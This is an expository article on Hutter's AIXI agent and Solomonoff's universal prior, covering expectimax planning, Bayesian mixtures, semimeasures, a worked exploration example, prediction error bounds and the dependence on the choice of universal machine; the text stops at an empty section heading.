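# AIXI and its mixture over all computable environments: why the prior is assumed, and what it buys and costs

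## How AIXI averages over every computable environment

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that acts in an unknown world. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighted average. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined sequential decision theory, the mathematics of planning for an agent that already knows the probabilities of everything that may happen to it, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, a method for predicting a sequence of symbols without knowing its source. The name is "AI" followed by the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted average.

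No program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, so AIXI is useful as a definition. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated precisely what problem a computer would have to solve in those cases. He proposed AIXI as a precise statement of that problem.

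### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy π is a rule that gives the next action for each history.

An environment, written ν, is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each possible next percept. The percept may depend on anything in the past but not on actions the agent has yet to take. The true environment, μ, is the one the agent is actually in. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two computers joined by two tapes. Each writes on the tape that the other reads, and each also has a private work tape.

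Rewards may be rare. An agent that plays chess might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move in between. What the agent tries to maximise is therefore the value of its policy: the expected future reward in an environment, given the history. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, each step $k$ has a discount $\gamma_k$, and the discounts from step $t$ onwards add up to a finite number $\Gamma_t$. The value is then

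$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots\right]$$

where the expectation takes the percepts from ν and the actions from π, starting at history $h$. With rewards between 0 and 1, dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well. The simplest discount is 1 up to a fixed lifetime $m$ and 0 afterwards, and in that case the value is just the average reward per remaining step.

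### Planning in a known environment

If μ is deterministic, each action has one certain result. An agent that knows μ could then list every possible course of behaviour over its lifetime, add up the rewards of each, and follow the one with the highest total. The list would be long but finite. Hutter remarks that this is unimpressive, since full knowledge of the environment has "trivialized everything".

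If μ involves chance, the agent works backwards from the end of its life. After the last step there is nothing left to gain. One step earlier, it can compute the expected reward of each action and take the best, which tells it what every history of that length is worth. It then does the same for the step before that. Leaving out the scaling, one stage of this calculation is

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha)\left[\,r+V^{*}_{\mu}(hae)\,\right]$$

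The sum averages over the environment's possible responses, and the maximum picks the agent's action. Repeating these two operations back to the present step is called expectimax, and Hutter calls the resulting agent AIμ. No other policy has a higher expected reward in μ.

How far ahead the agent looks matters a great deal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that if a chess player were rewarded only at the end of a won game, an agent that maximised only its next reward would play terribly. It would still play badly if it were also rewarded for each captured piece.

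Most planning methods describe the world by a modest number of states that the agent visits repeatedly. AIμ uses the complete history as its state, so every state occurs at most once in a lifetime. Hutter has in mind an agent whose typical action and percept together take about $2^{16}$ bits and which lives for about $2^{32}$ steps. It will meet a vanishing fraction of the roughly $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept, usually none of them twice. This lack of repetition does no harm if the agent knows μ, because μ supplies a probability for situations that have never come up. Without μ, the agent cannot learn by counting what happened the last time it was in the same situation, because it has never been in the same situation before. It has to generalize from the past to histories that are merely similar, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* adds that no obvious general measure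 of similarity between histories exists.

### A mixture in place of the true environment

Hutter's step was to leave the planning alone and change what goes into it. Wherever μ stands in the calculation, he writes ξ, a weighted average of all the environments that the agent might be in. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of candidate environments and give each ν in it a starting weight $w_\nu$ above zero, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture is

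$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The double bar separates percepts from actions. The mixture assigns probabilities only to the percepts and takes the actions as given, since the agent chooses them.

As the history grows, environments that predicted it badly lose share. The weights after this adjustment are the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives them as

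$$w_\nu(h)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

If two environments start with equal weight, and one assigned the latest percept a probability of 1/2 and the other 3/4, their relative weights become 2/5 and 3/5. An environment that assigned the percept zero probability drops to zero weight permanently. The mixture's next prediction is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by these updated values. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this posterior mixture as the "world model" that AIXI plans with.

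So far this is ordinary Bayesian practice, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which environments to include or what weights to start from. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course slides, Hutter bases both choices on old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations, so AIXI's class contains every environment that a program can generate, and each starts with a weight above zero. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many programs and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Hutter therefore uses Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits.

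Measuring simplicity as a number requires a universal machine, which is a computer that can run every program. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give the usual construction. They list all machines as $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and give each machine $T_i$ a code word $I(i)$. The universal machine $U$ reads the code word and then runs $T_i$ on the rest of its input $p$, so $U(I(i)p)=T_i(p)$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on $U$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

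The universal prior gives each environment $\nu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The power of two can be read as a coin-flip probability. If fair coin flips supplied the universal machine's input bits, a particular program of $\ell$ bits would turn up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so that these probabilities add up to no more than 1.

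Hutter's slides illustrate the prior with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number is 5 if the rule is "count upwards" and 29 if the rule is $i^4-10i^3+35i^2-49i+24$. Both rules fit the first four terms, but the second takes a longer program, so most of the weight goes to 5, while 29 keeps a small share in case it is correct.

Even an agent with no knowledge has to favour some sequences of percepts over others, because if it treats them all as equally likely, the past carries no information about the future and it cannot learn. The "no free lunch" theorems assume this uniform case and prove that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible data. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) points out that Solomonoff's prior also starts from a uniform distribution, but over the input of a universal machine instead of over the data. Random bits produce short programs more often than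 long ones, and regular sequences have short programs, so the prior favours regular sequences and the theorems no longer apply. I would not call this a proof that the world is simple, and it is not offered as one. The prior makes learning possible by betting that short programs generate the agent's percepts.

Because every term in the mixture is positive, the sum ξ is at least as large as any single term. So $\xi\ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$ for every environment ν in the class, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine. Solomonoff's guarantee that the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities depends on this inequality.

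### The formula, read from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The innermost sum, on the right, runs over programs $q$. It is computed for the actual history so far followed by one possible future, which specifies every action and percept up to step $m$. Each program runs on the universal machine with the actions from both as input. If it reproduces every percept, past and future, it contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to the sum, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The total is the mixture's weight for that future. A program that gets even one past percept wrong contributes to no future, and this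 elimination is the only learning in the formula.

The term in square brackets is the reward that the imagined future would bring. Multiplying it by the weight to its right gives that future's contribution to the expected reward.

The maxima and sums on the left are the expectimax calculation of the known-environment agent, with ξ in place of μ. They must alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the earlier percepts. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would have to fix all its actions in advance and could not use what it learned along the way.

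The weights in the formula do not add up to 1, but they don't have to, because dividing them all by their total would fix this without changing which action scores highest.

AIXI can also be defined as the policy with the highest average total reward across all programs, where each program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Hutter showed that this form gives the same actions as the first. Recent work tends to use the shorter form. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ, which makes it the best possible agent on average under its prior.

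### Random environments and programs that stop

Each program in the formula is deterministic, so it always returns the same percepts given the same actions. The formula therefore seems at first to leave out the many environments that involve chance.

Stochastic environments enter the mixture through the second half of the program. A program for $U$ consists of a code word that names a machine, followed by input for that machine. One machine copies its input to its output, and its code word is $c$ bits long. The shortest program that uses this machine to produce a given sequence of $n$ binary percepts is the code word followed by those $n$ bits. Its weight is $2^{-(c+n)}$, or $2^{-c}\times 2^{-n}$. The second factor is the probability that a fair coin produces that sequence. Together, the deterministic programs that begin with this code word behave exactly like one coin-flipping environment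 with a weight of $2^{-c}$.

A slightly different machine models a biased coin. It reads two bits for each percept and outputs 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. Three of the four pairs produce a 1, so the combined weight of the programs that fit a given sequence is proportional to the probability of that sequence under a coin that shows 1 three times in four. Every flip eliminates the programs that output the wrong result, but three quarters of the remaining weight is always on programs that output 1 next.

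Hutter proved in 2000 that the sum over deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a sum over probabilistic environments weighted by $2^{-K}$. Wood and colleagues sharpened this result for sequences without actions, showing that feeding random bits to universal machines gives exactly the same set of priors as mixing probabilistic environments. *Universal Learning Theory* gives the intuition that probabilistic environments are already averages of deterministic ones, so including them separately adds nothing new.

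Some programs stop producing percepts. A program may print ten percepts and halt, or compute forever without printing an eleventh. Its weight counts towards the first ten percepts but not towards any continuation of them, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one. A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. It satisfies $\nu(x)\ge\sum_b\nu(xb)$, where an ordinary probability distribution would have an equals sign.

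No general procedure can tell a program that has stopped producing output from one that is merely slow, so there is no general way to exclude the stopped ones. If they are kept, the mixture is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. It does this by running all programs side by side and adding the weight of each one that reproduces the percepts to a total. The total only rises, but nobody knows how much is still missing. Leike and Hutter consider the mixture that keeps only programs with endless output, and report that no program can approximate it even in the limit. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one is also possible, but then no program can approximate them from below. The standard definition lets the probabilities sum to less than one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI's class as the lower semicomputable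 chronological conditional semimeasures, where "chronological" means that percepts do not depend on later actions.

The shortfall can change which action an agent chooses, depending on how value is defined. Leike and Hutter, who informally interpret the shortfall as the chance that the environment ends, construct an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever but gives no more rewards. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the first action. An agent built on Hutter's original definition of value for an unlimited lifetime takes the second, because that definition counts only the rewards in histories that never end. The one-line formula has a similar problem. A program that halts before step $m$ doesn't produce a complete future, so the formula leaves out even the rewards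 it would have given before halting. Leike and Hutter fix this by defining value to include every reward received, which is the definition used here.

### A choice between Left and Right

The calculation can be done by hand with two programs instead of infinitely many. The agent has two actions, Left and Right, and perceives only its reward. Program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.6 for Left and 0 for Right. Program B is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 0.6 for Left and 1 for Right. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 of the total.

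Left has the higher expected next reward, because it gives 0.6 for certain while Right gives 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. But Left gives the same reward under both programs, so choosing it never changes the agent's weights, which are still 2/3 and 1/3 after a hundred steps of Left. Choosing Right once is enough to identify the program. A reward of 1 eliminates program A and raises B's posterior to 1, and a reward of 0 does the reverse.

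Suppose four steps remain. If the agent tries Right and gets 1, it will choose Right for the other three steps and end with 4. If it gets 0, it will return to Left and end with 1.8. The average is $\frac13\times 4+\frac23\times 1.8\approx 2.53$, while Left throughout brings 2.4. On the scale from 0 to 1, the two values are about 0.63 and 0.60. For other lifetimes the totals are:

| Steps remaining | Left throughout | Right once, then the better action |
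|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 |

The two plans tie with three steps left. With more than three, AIXI tries Right immediately, because waiting would leave fewer steps in which to use the answer. For example, with four steps left, choosing Left once and then trying Right brings only 2.4.

AIXI explores without a separate reward for exploration because its formula alternates maxima and sums, so the agent's plan includes what it will do after each possible result. Many other learning methods add exploration explicitly, for instance by making the agent act at random now and then. Without the alternation, exploring would have no advantage in this example. Among plans fixed in advance, every Right is worth 1/3 on average and every Left 0.6, so the best plan for four steps is Left four times.

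An agent told in advance which program it faced would average 2.93 over four steps, 0.4 more than AIXI. The difference is the reward AIXI forgoes by trying Right in a world that turns out to be A. The total loss stays at 0.4 for any longer lifetime, so the loss per step approaches zero.

If program B is $d$ bits longer than program A, Right is worth trying only when more than $1.5\times 2^d$ steps remain. The threshold is three steps for one extra bit, as in the table, and 1,536 steps for ten.

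The real mixture never becomes as certain as the one in this example. Suppose we add a third program, 6 bits long, that gives a reward of 0.6 for Left, 0 for the first Right and 1 for every later Right. If the first Right gives 0, program B is ruled out, but A and the new program both remain, with weights in the ratio 16 to 1. Trying Right again is then worthwhile if more than 24 steps remain. The real mixture always contains another program of this sort, longer and with less weight, so AIXI does not rule out surprises. It stops looking for them once the expected gain is less than the expected loss from trying.

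### What the agent knows at the start

AIXI starts with a list of possible actions and a list of possible percepts, both finite in the standard treatment. It can read the reward from each percept, and it has a fixed universal machine and a known horizon, which is how far ahead its rewards count. Hutter regards the horizon as the only one of these choices that matters much, and in the Left and Right example, changing it by a single step changes the action. AIXI does not know the rules of its environment or which actions lead to reward, since each program has to predict the reward too. It also does not assume that situations recur, that the rules stay the same over time, or that its observations show everything relevant. Hutter's one assumption about the world is that some computable probability distribution generates the percepts. Leike and Hutter observe that Bayesian agents typically do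 well only when the true environment is in their class, and they call the assumption weak for AIXI because its class is so large. That is a reasonable description of the assumption that the environment is in the class, but the weights AIXI gives to environments are a stronger commitment. If the program that rewards Right were 20 bits longer than its rival, AIXI would not try Right even once unless more than 1.5 million steps remained.

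## Predicting a sequence whose source is unknown

The universal prior has its strongest guarantee when the predictions do not affect the sequence being predicted. The predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives the probability that it will be a 1. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls such a setting passive. Taking an umbrella, for example, does not affect the weather. The environment then reduces to a source, a rule that gives the probability of the next bit from the bits so far. The predictor does not know the true source, μ.

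### Equal weight on every sequence

Without any information about μ, a predictor might give all sequences equal weight. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so each would get a weight of $2^{-n}$. After $t$ bits, $2^{n-t}$ of the strings still match the bits observed, and exactly half of them continue with a 1. The probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2 at every step, even after a thousand 1s in a row.

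Under these weights, no way of guessing is better than any other. A rule that guesses each bit from the earlier ones, such as "repeat the last bit", is right every time on exactly one of the $2^n$ strings, wrong every time on exactly one, and makes a single mistake on exactly $n$. Every rule has the same counts, because each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs on exactly one string. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems.

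The theorems show that a preference for some sequences over others must come from somewhere other than the data. They do not show that all methods do equally well on the data we meet in practice. They weight all sequences equally, which amounts to the strong assumption that a fair coin produced the data. Fewer than $2^{980}$ programs are shorter than 980 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a million of the 1,000-bit strings. Equal weights therefore make it almost certain, before any data arrives, that no program could shorten the string by more than 2 percent.

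Assigning equal weight also requires choosing the alternatives to spread it over. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) imagine a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. The carrot has probability 1/3 if the three objects get equal weight, but 1/2 if the categories "fruit" and "vegetable" do.

Laplace spread the weight evenly over the possible biases of a coin instead of over strings, and the resulting predictor does learn. After $n$ bits, of which $n_1$ were 1s, the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. Laplace applied this rule to 1,826,213 recorded sunrises, about 5,000 years' worth, and put the chance that the sun would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

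Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows where Laplace's rule fails. Suppose there are a million ravens and the first 100 are black. The rule gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 101/1,000,001, or about 0.01 percent. For an infinite population the probability is zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it, because the rule spreads its starting weight over a continuum of biases and leaves none for any single bias. If half the starting weight goes to the hypothesis that every raven is black, its probability after 100 black ravens is about 99 percent. As a natural next step, Hutter gives some weight to every bias that a program can compute, which the universal prior does.

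### From a starting weight to a bound on the error

Solomonoff published his method in a two-part paper in 1964. He acknowledged in his abstract of the first part, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that "few rigorous results are presented". He examined the accuracy of the method's predictions only informally and worked through some examples, including tosses of a biased coin, for which it reproduced Laplace's rule. The mathematician Leonid Levin later supplied the inequality needed for a proof of accuracy, which Solomonoff published in 1978.

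As with AIXI's mixture, the sum is at least as large as any single term. For the true source and a string $x$, this gives

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;w_\mu\,\mu(x)\;=\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the same for every string, however long. If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the mixture gives every string at least $2^{-100}$ times its true probability.

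The next step turns this ratio into a loss. The log loss of a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the losses add up to $-\log_2\xi(x)$ for the mixture and $-\log_2\mu(x)$ for a predictor that knows the source. By dominance, the difference is

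$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;K(\mu)$$

So the mixture's total extra loss from not knowing the source is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, even over an infinite sequence.

A limit on extra log loss also limits how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones. At some step, let $y$ be the true probability of a 1 and $z$ the mixture's. The expected extra log loss at that step, now in natural logarithms, is the right-hand side of

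$$2(y-z)^2\;\le\;y\ln\frac{y}{z}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

The inequality is a standard one. If the true probability is 0.75 and the mixture gives 0.5, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is about 0.131. Adding up all the steps, and multiplying $K(\mu)$ by $\ln 2$ to convert bits to natural logarithms, gives Solomonoff's theorem:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)\;\approx\;0.35\,K(\mu)$$

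Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$, and the expectation is over sequences drawn from μ. For a source with a 100-bit description, the squared errors over infinitely many predictions add up to at most about 35 on average.

The constant depends on how the error is measured. Solomonoff's abstract of the 1978 paper gives the bound as $-\tfrac12\ln C$, where $C$ is the dominance factor, and substituting $C=2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives the formula above. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* and Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* have the same factor of one half. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* instead gives $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or 69 for the same source, because it uses the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the discrepancies for both possible values of the next bit.

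Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. Solomonoff's proof rescales them to add up to one. He reports that Peter Gács proved the theorem without rescaling, but with a larger constant. Changing the universal machine changes $K(\mu)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the source.

### What a total of 35 allows

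Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so on average the mixture can be off by that much at most about 3,500 times, and by more than 0.5 at most about 139 times. For the total with the limit of 69, Hutter gives a probability of at most $e^{-c/2}$ that a particular sequence exceeds the limit by $c$, which is under 1 percent when $c$ is 10.

The bound does not determine when the errors happen. A short program can print a million 0s followed by 1s forever, and the mixture will be badly wrong at the change after predicting well for a million steps. Solomonoff wrote that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the data. If he meant every bit, the claim is too strong. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that such a rate follows only if the errors never increase again.

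Solomonoff discussed a sudden change of subject, in which a predictor answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and then gets questions about linguistics. He explained that a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer program than one that can answer only algebra questions. $K(\mu)$ is therefore larger, and the theorem permits more error.

The bound can be very loose for complicated sources. If the shortest program for a source is a megabyte (8 million bits) long, the bound allows a total squared error of about 2.8 million. A predictor that always answered 1/2 would need at least 11 million bits of data to accumulate that much error, so the theorem does not guarantee that the mixture does any better until then. For the 100-bit source, the corresponding figure is 139 bits. The theorem applies to every source in the class, but it is most useful when the source's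 shortest program is short compared with the data.

Prior knowledge can make the bound much smaller. Someone who knows that the source is one of eight candidates can give each a weight of 1/8, which limits the summed squared error to about 1. The universal prior is for cases where nobody can supply such a list.

If the source is deterministic, counting errors gives a stronger result. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit with the higher probability under the mixture. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the predictor makes at most $K(\mu)$ wrong guesses. A sequence generated by a 100-bit program therefore leads to at most 100 wrong guesses, even if it is infinite. *Monotone Conditional Complexity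 Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* has a similar result for the probabilities themselves, which fall short of 1 on the true bits by a total of at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

Noisy sources are harder, because even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes. Solomonoff's theorem leaves open the possibility that this informed predictor makes finitely many errors and the mixture infinitely many. The informed predictor's chance of error might fall like $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum, while the mixture's falls like $1/n$, which does not. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* rules this out. Hutter considers predictors that guess each bit at random with the probabilities they assign to it. If the informed one makes $E$ errors on average, the mixture makes at most about

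$$H+\sqrt{2EH}$$

more, where $H$ is $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, $H$ is about 69 for the 100-bit source. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the mixture makes at most about 1,250 more, or 12 percent. At a million errors the excess is at most about 1.2 percent.

These comparisons assume that both predictors see the same bits. An agent's actions change what it sees next, and Hutter describes the convergence results for AIXI as much weaker than those for passive prediction.

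Dominance only requires the weights to be positive, so the argument would work with many other priors. Hutter's case for $2^{-K}$ is that no other prior with a short description does much better. If a program can compute some other set of weights $w'$ (or approximate it from below), then

$$K(\mu)\;\le\;-\log_2 w'_\mu+K(w')$$

up to a constant. The left side is what the universal prior pays for not knowing the source, and $-\log_2 w'_\mu$ is what the other prior pays. If 50 bits are enough to describe the other prior, it saves at most about 50 bits of log loss on any source. An alternative can save more only if its own description is long, which usually means that someone has built knowledge of the source into it.

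### Why the class contains what programs can approximate

The theorem holds only if μ is in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* asks which class makes that assumption least restrictive, and the obvious answer is a large one. Laplace's predictor, for example, uses a small class that contains only coins with a fixed bias, and it fails on the sequence 010101… because its probability for a 1 converges to 1/2. The squared error is then about 0.25 at every step, so the total grows without limit, even though a very short program prints the sequence.

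The class of all computable probability distributions would avoid this. A source is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next bit, even if no program can predict the bit itself. A fair coin is computable in this sense, because a program can print 1/2 before every toss. Hutter considers the class large enough in practice, since a physical system outside it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that programs can carry out every mechanical procedure. Solomonoff originally defined his mixture over this class.

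No program can list the members of this class. If one could, another program could compute the mixture to any desired accuracy, giving a computable predictor that dominates every computable source. No such predictor exists. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing the bit it gives the lower probability. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor gives each bit a probability of at most about 1/2, and so gives the first $n$ bits a probability of about $2^{-n}$ or less. Dominance would require that probability to stay above some fixed positive number, because the true source gives the sequence a probability of 1. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable sequence.

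Levin solved this by enlarging the class slightly to include all lower semicomputable semimeasures, among them those defined by programs that may stop producing bits. A single program can list the whole class. It runs every candidate and accepts each increase in the candidate's estimated probabilities only if the semimeasure inequality still holds. A valid candidate is left unchanged, and an invalid one keeps the last values that satisfied the inequality. The mixture over this list is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the same class.

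Every class whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on has a mixture that dominates it, but a program may not be able to approximate that mixture. Hutter worked out whether one can for several standard classes. A distribution is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, though they may rise and fall on the way and nobody can tell when they have settled.

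| Sources to dominate | By a predictor computable to any accuracy? | By one approximable from below? | By one that is limit-computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computable distributions | No | Yes | Yes |
| All lower semicomputable semimeasures | No | Yes | Yes |
| All limit-computable distributions | No | No | No |

The class in the second row is the largest of the standard classes for which any of these predictors exists, and Hutter gives this as the reason for its special role. But Jürgen Schmidhuber found a larger class that also contains its own mixture, and Hutter notes that no largest class exists. The choice therefore has a good mathematical reason but is partly a convention.

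### A source that no program computes

If μ is outside the class, it has no weight in the mixture, and the limit of $0.35\,K(\mu)$ no longer applies. Part of the guarantee still holds, because dominance applies to every string, whatever its source. For any source ν in the class, the mixture's log loss on any sequence is at most $K(\nu)$ bits more than that of a predictor that uses ν.

How much the mixture helps depends on whether some program closely approximates μ. Consider a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute. Ten binary digits give the bias to within about 1/2,000, and if the bias is near 1/2, using this approximation for a million tosses adds less than one bit of expected log loss. The mixture contains a coin with the approximate bias, and having to learn which coin it is adds at most ten bits plus the length of the rest of the program. Longer sequences need roughly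 one more digit each time the number of tosses quadruples, so the total extra loss grows without limit, but the extra loss per toss approaches zero. Hutter claims that the universal mixture does better than the usual continuous priors even when the source is uncomputable.

The sequence at the other extreme always takes the bit to which the mixture gives lower probability. No program can generate it, because the mixture would then have learned to predict it. The mixture gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2 and so incurs at least one bit of log loss per step, which is no better than always assigning probability 1/2. By the same comparison, a predictor that uses any ν in the class loses at least $n-K(\nu)$ bits over the first $n$ steps. A 100-bit program could therefore reduce log loss by at most 100 bits relative to always assigning 1/2, however long the sequence ran.

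## Two predictors that measure simplicity in different languages

Solomonoff's guarantee holds on every universal machine, but the machine determines which programs are short. Suppose two predictors use the same method on different machines, U and V. A program written for V will run on U if it follows a translator, a block of code that makes U behave exactly like V for the rest of its input. Let the shortest translator in each direction be 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about the length of one long sentence of plain text.

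Putting the translator in front of the shortest V-program for anything gives a U-program that is 1,000 bits longer, and the same works in reverse. The two measures of complexity therefore never differ by more than 1,000 bits. The general statement is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x$$

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* identifies the constant in each direction as the length of the shortest translator. According to *Law without law* (2017), the usual response to results of this kind is to pick any universal machine and define everything on it.

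The constant can still be large. If it is 1,000 bits, the starting weights that the two predictors give a source, $2^{-K}$, can differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The odds between two sources can differ by the square of that if one has a shorter program on U and the other has a shorter program on V. A source with a 100-bit program on U may need 1,100 bits on V, which raises the limit on the summed squared error from about 35 to about 381. Until V's predictor has seen about 1,525 bits, that limit does not guarantee that it beats a predictor that always answers 1/2.

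Both predictors still converge to the true probabilities if a computable source generates the data, because 35 and 381 are both finite. They also converge to each other. Sven Neth derives this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two Bayesians agree on which events have probability zero, each assigns probability 1 to their largest disagreement about any event shrinking to zero as they see more of the same data. The two mixtures meet this condition because each gives every string at least $2^{-1000}$ times the probability the other gives it.

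Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for every pair of such predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Every computable source has probability zero of producing one of these sequences.

The theorem also requires that we fix the machines before looking at the data. In Müller's example of what happens otherwise, suppose we toss a coin a million times and call the result $s$. On an ordinary machine, $s$ almost certainly has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But after seeing $s$, we can build a machine that prints $s$ if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to the ordinary machine. The new machine is also universal, and it gives $s$ a probability above 1/2.

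A predictor based on this machine would do little worse than the ordinary one, although the machine looks absurd. Every ordinary program is only one bit longer on it, so the predictor's log loss on any string is at most one bit higher. A predictor can do much worse only if it is based on a machine on which ordinary programs are long.

### Ten zeros in a row

Neth's example is a sequence that starts with ten 0s. Two rules that fit it are "print 0 forever" and "print ten 0s, then print 1 forever". In a familiar programming language, the second rule takes a longer program because it needs a counter. Suppose the two programs are 20 and 40 bits long on machine U. If these were the only candidates, U's predictor would assign a probability of about one in a million to the next bit being a 1.

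A language designer can reverse the lengths by making the second rule a basic command, so that it takes 20 bits on V and "print 0 forever" takes 40. V's predictor then predicts a 1, with the same confidence. The ten 0s don't change the odds between the rules, because both rules gave each 0 a probability of 1.

Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented and in 1955 defined to apply to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the next one will be grue only if it is blue. Whether grue has a longer definition than green depends on which words the language treats as basic, so length alone doesn't justify dismissing grue.

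If the eleventh bit is 0, V's predictor drops the rule that failed. It may then predict the change after a thousand 0s, and after that at a million. "Print 0 forever" has a 40-bit program on V, so the bound for deterministic sources allows V's predictor at most 40 wrong predictions in an infinite run of 0s, but there is no limit on how late the fortieth can come. Neth therefore grants that the predictors agree in the long run, but finds no argument in the theory for expecting the next emerald to be green after any finite number of green ones.

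### The case for giving short programs more weight

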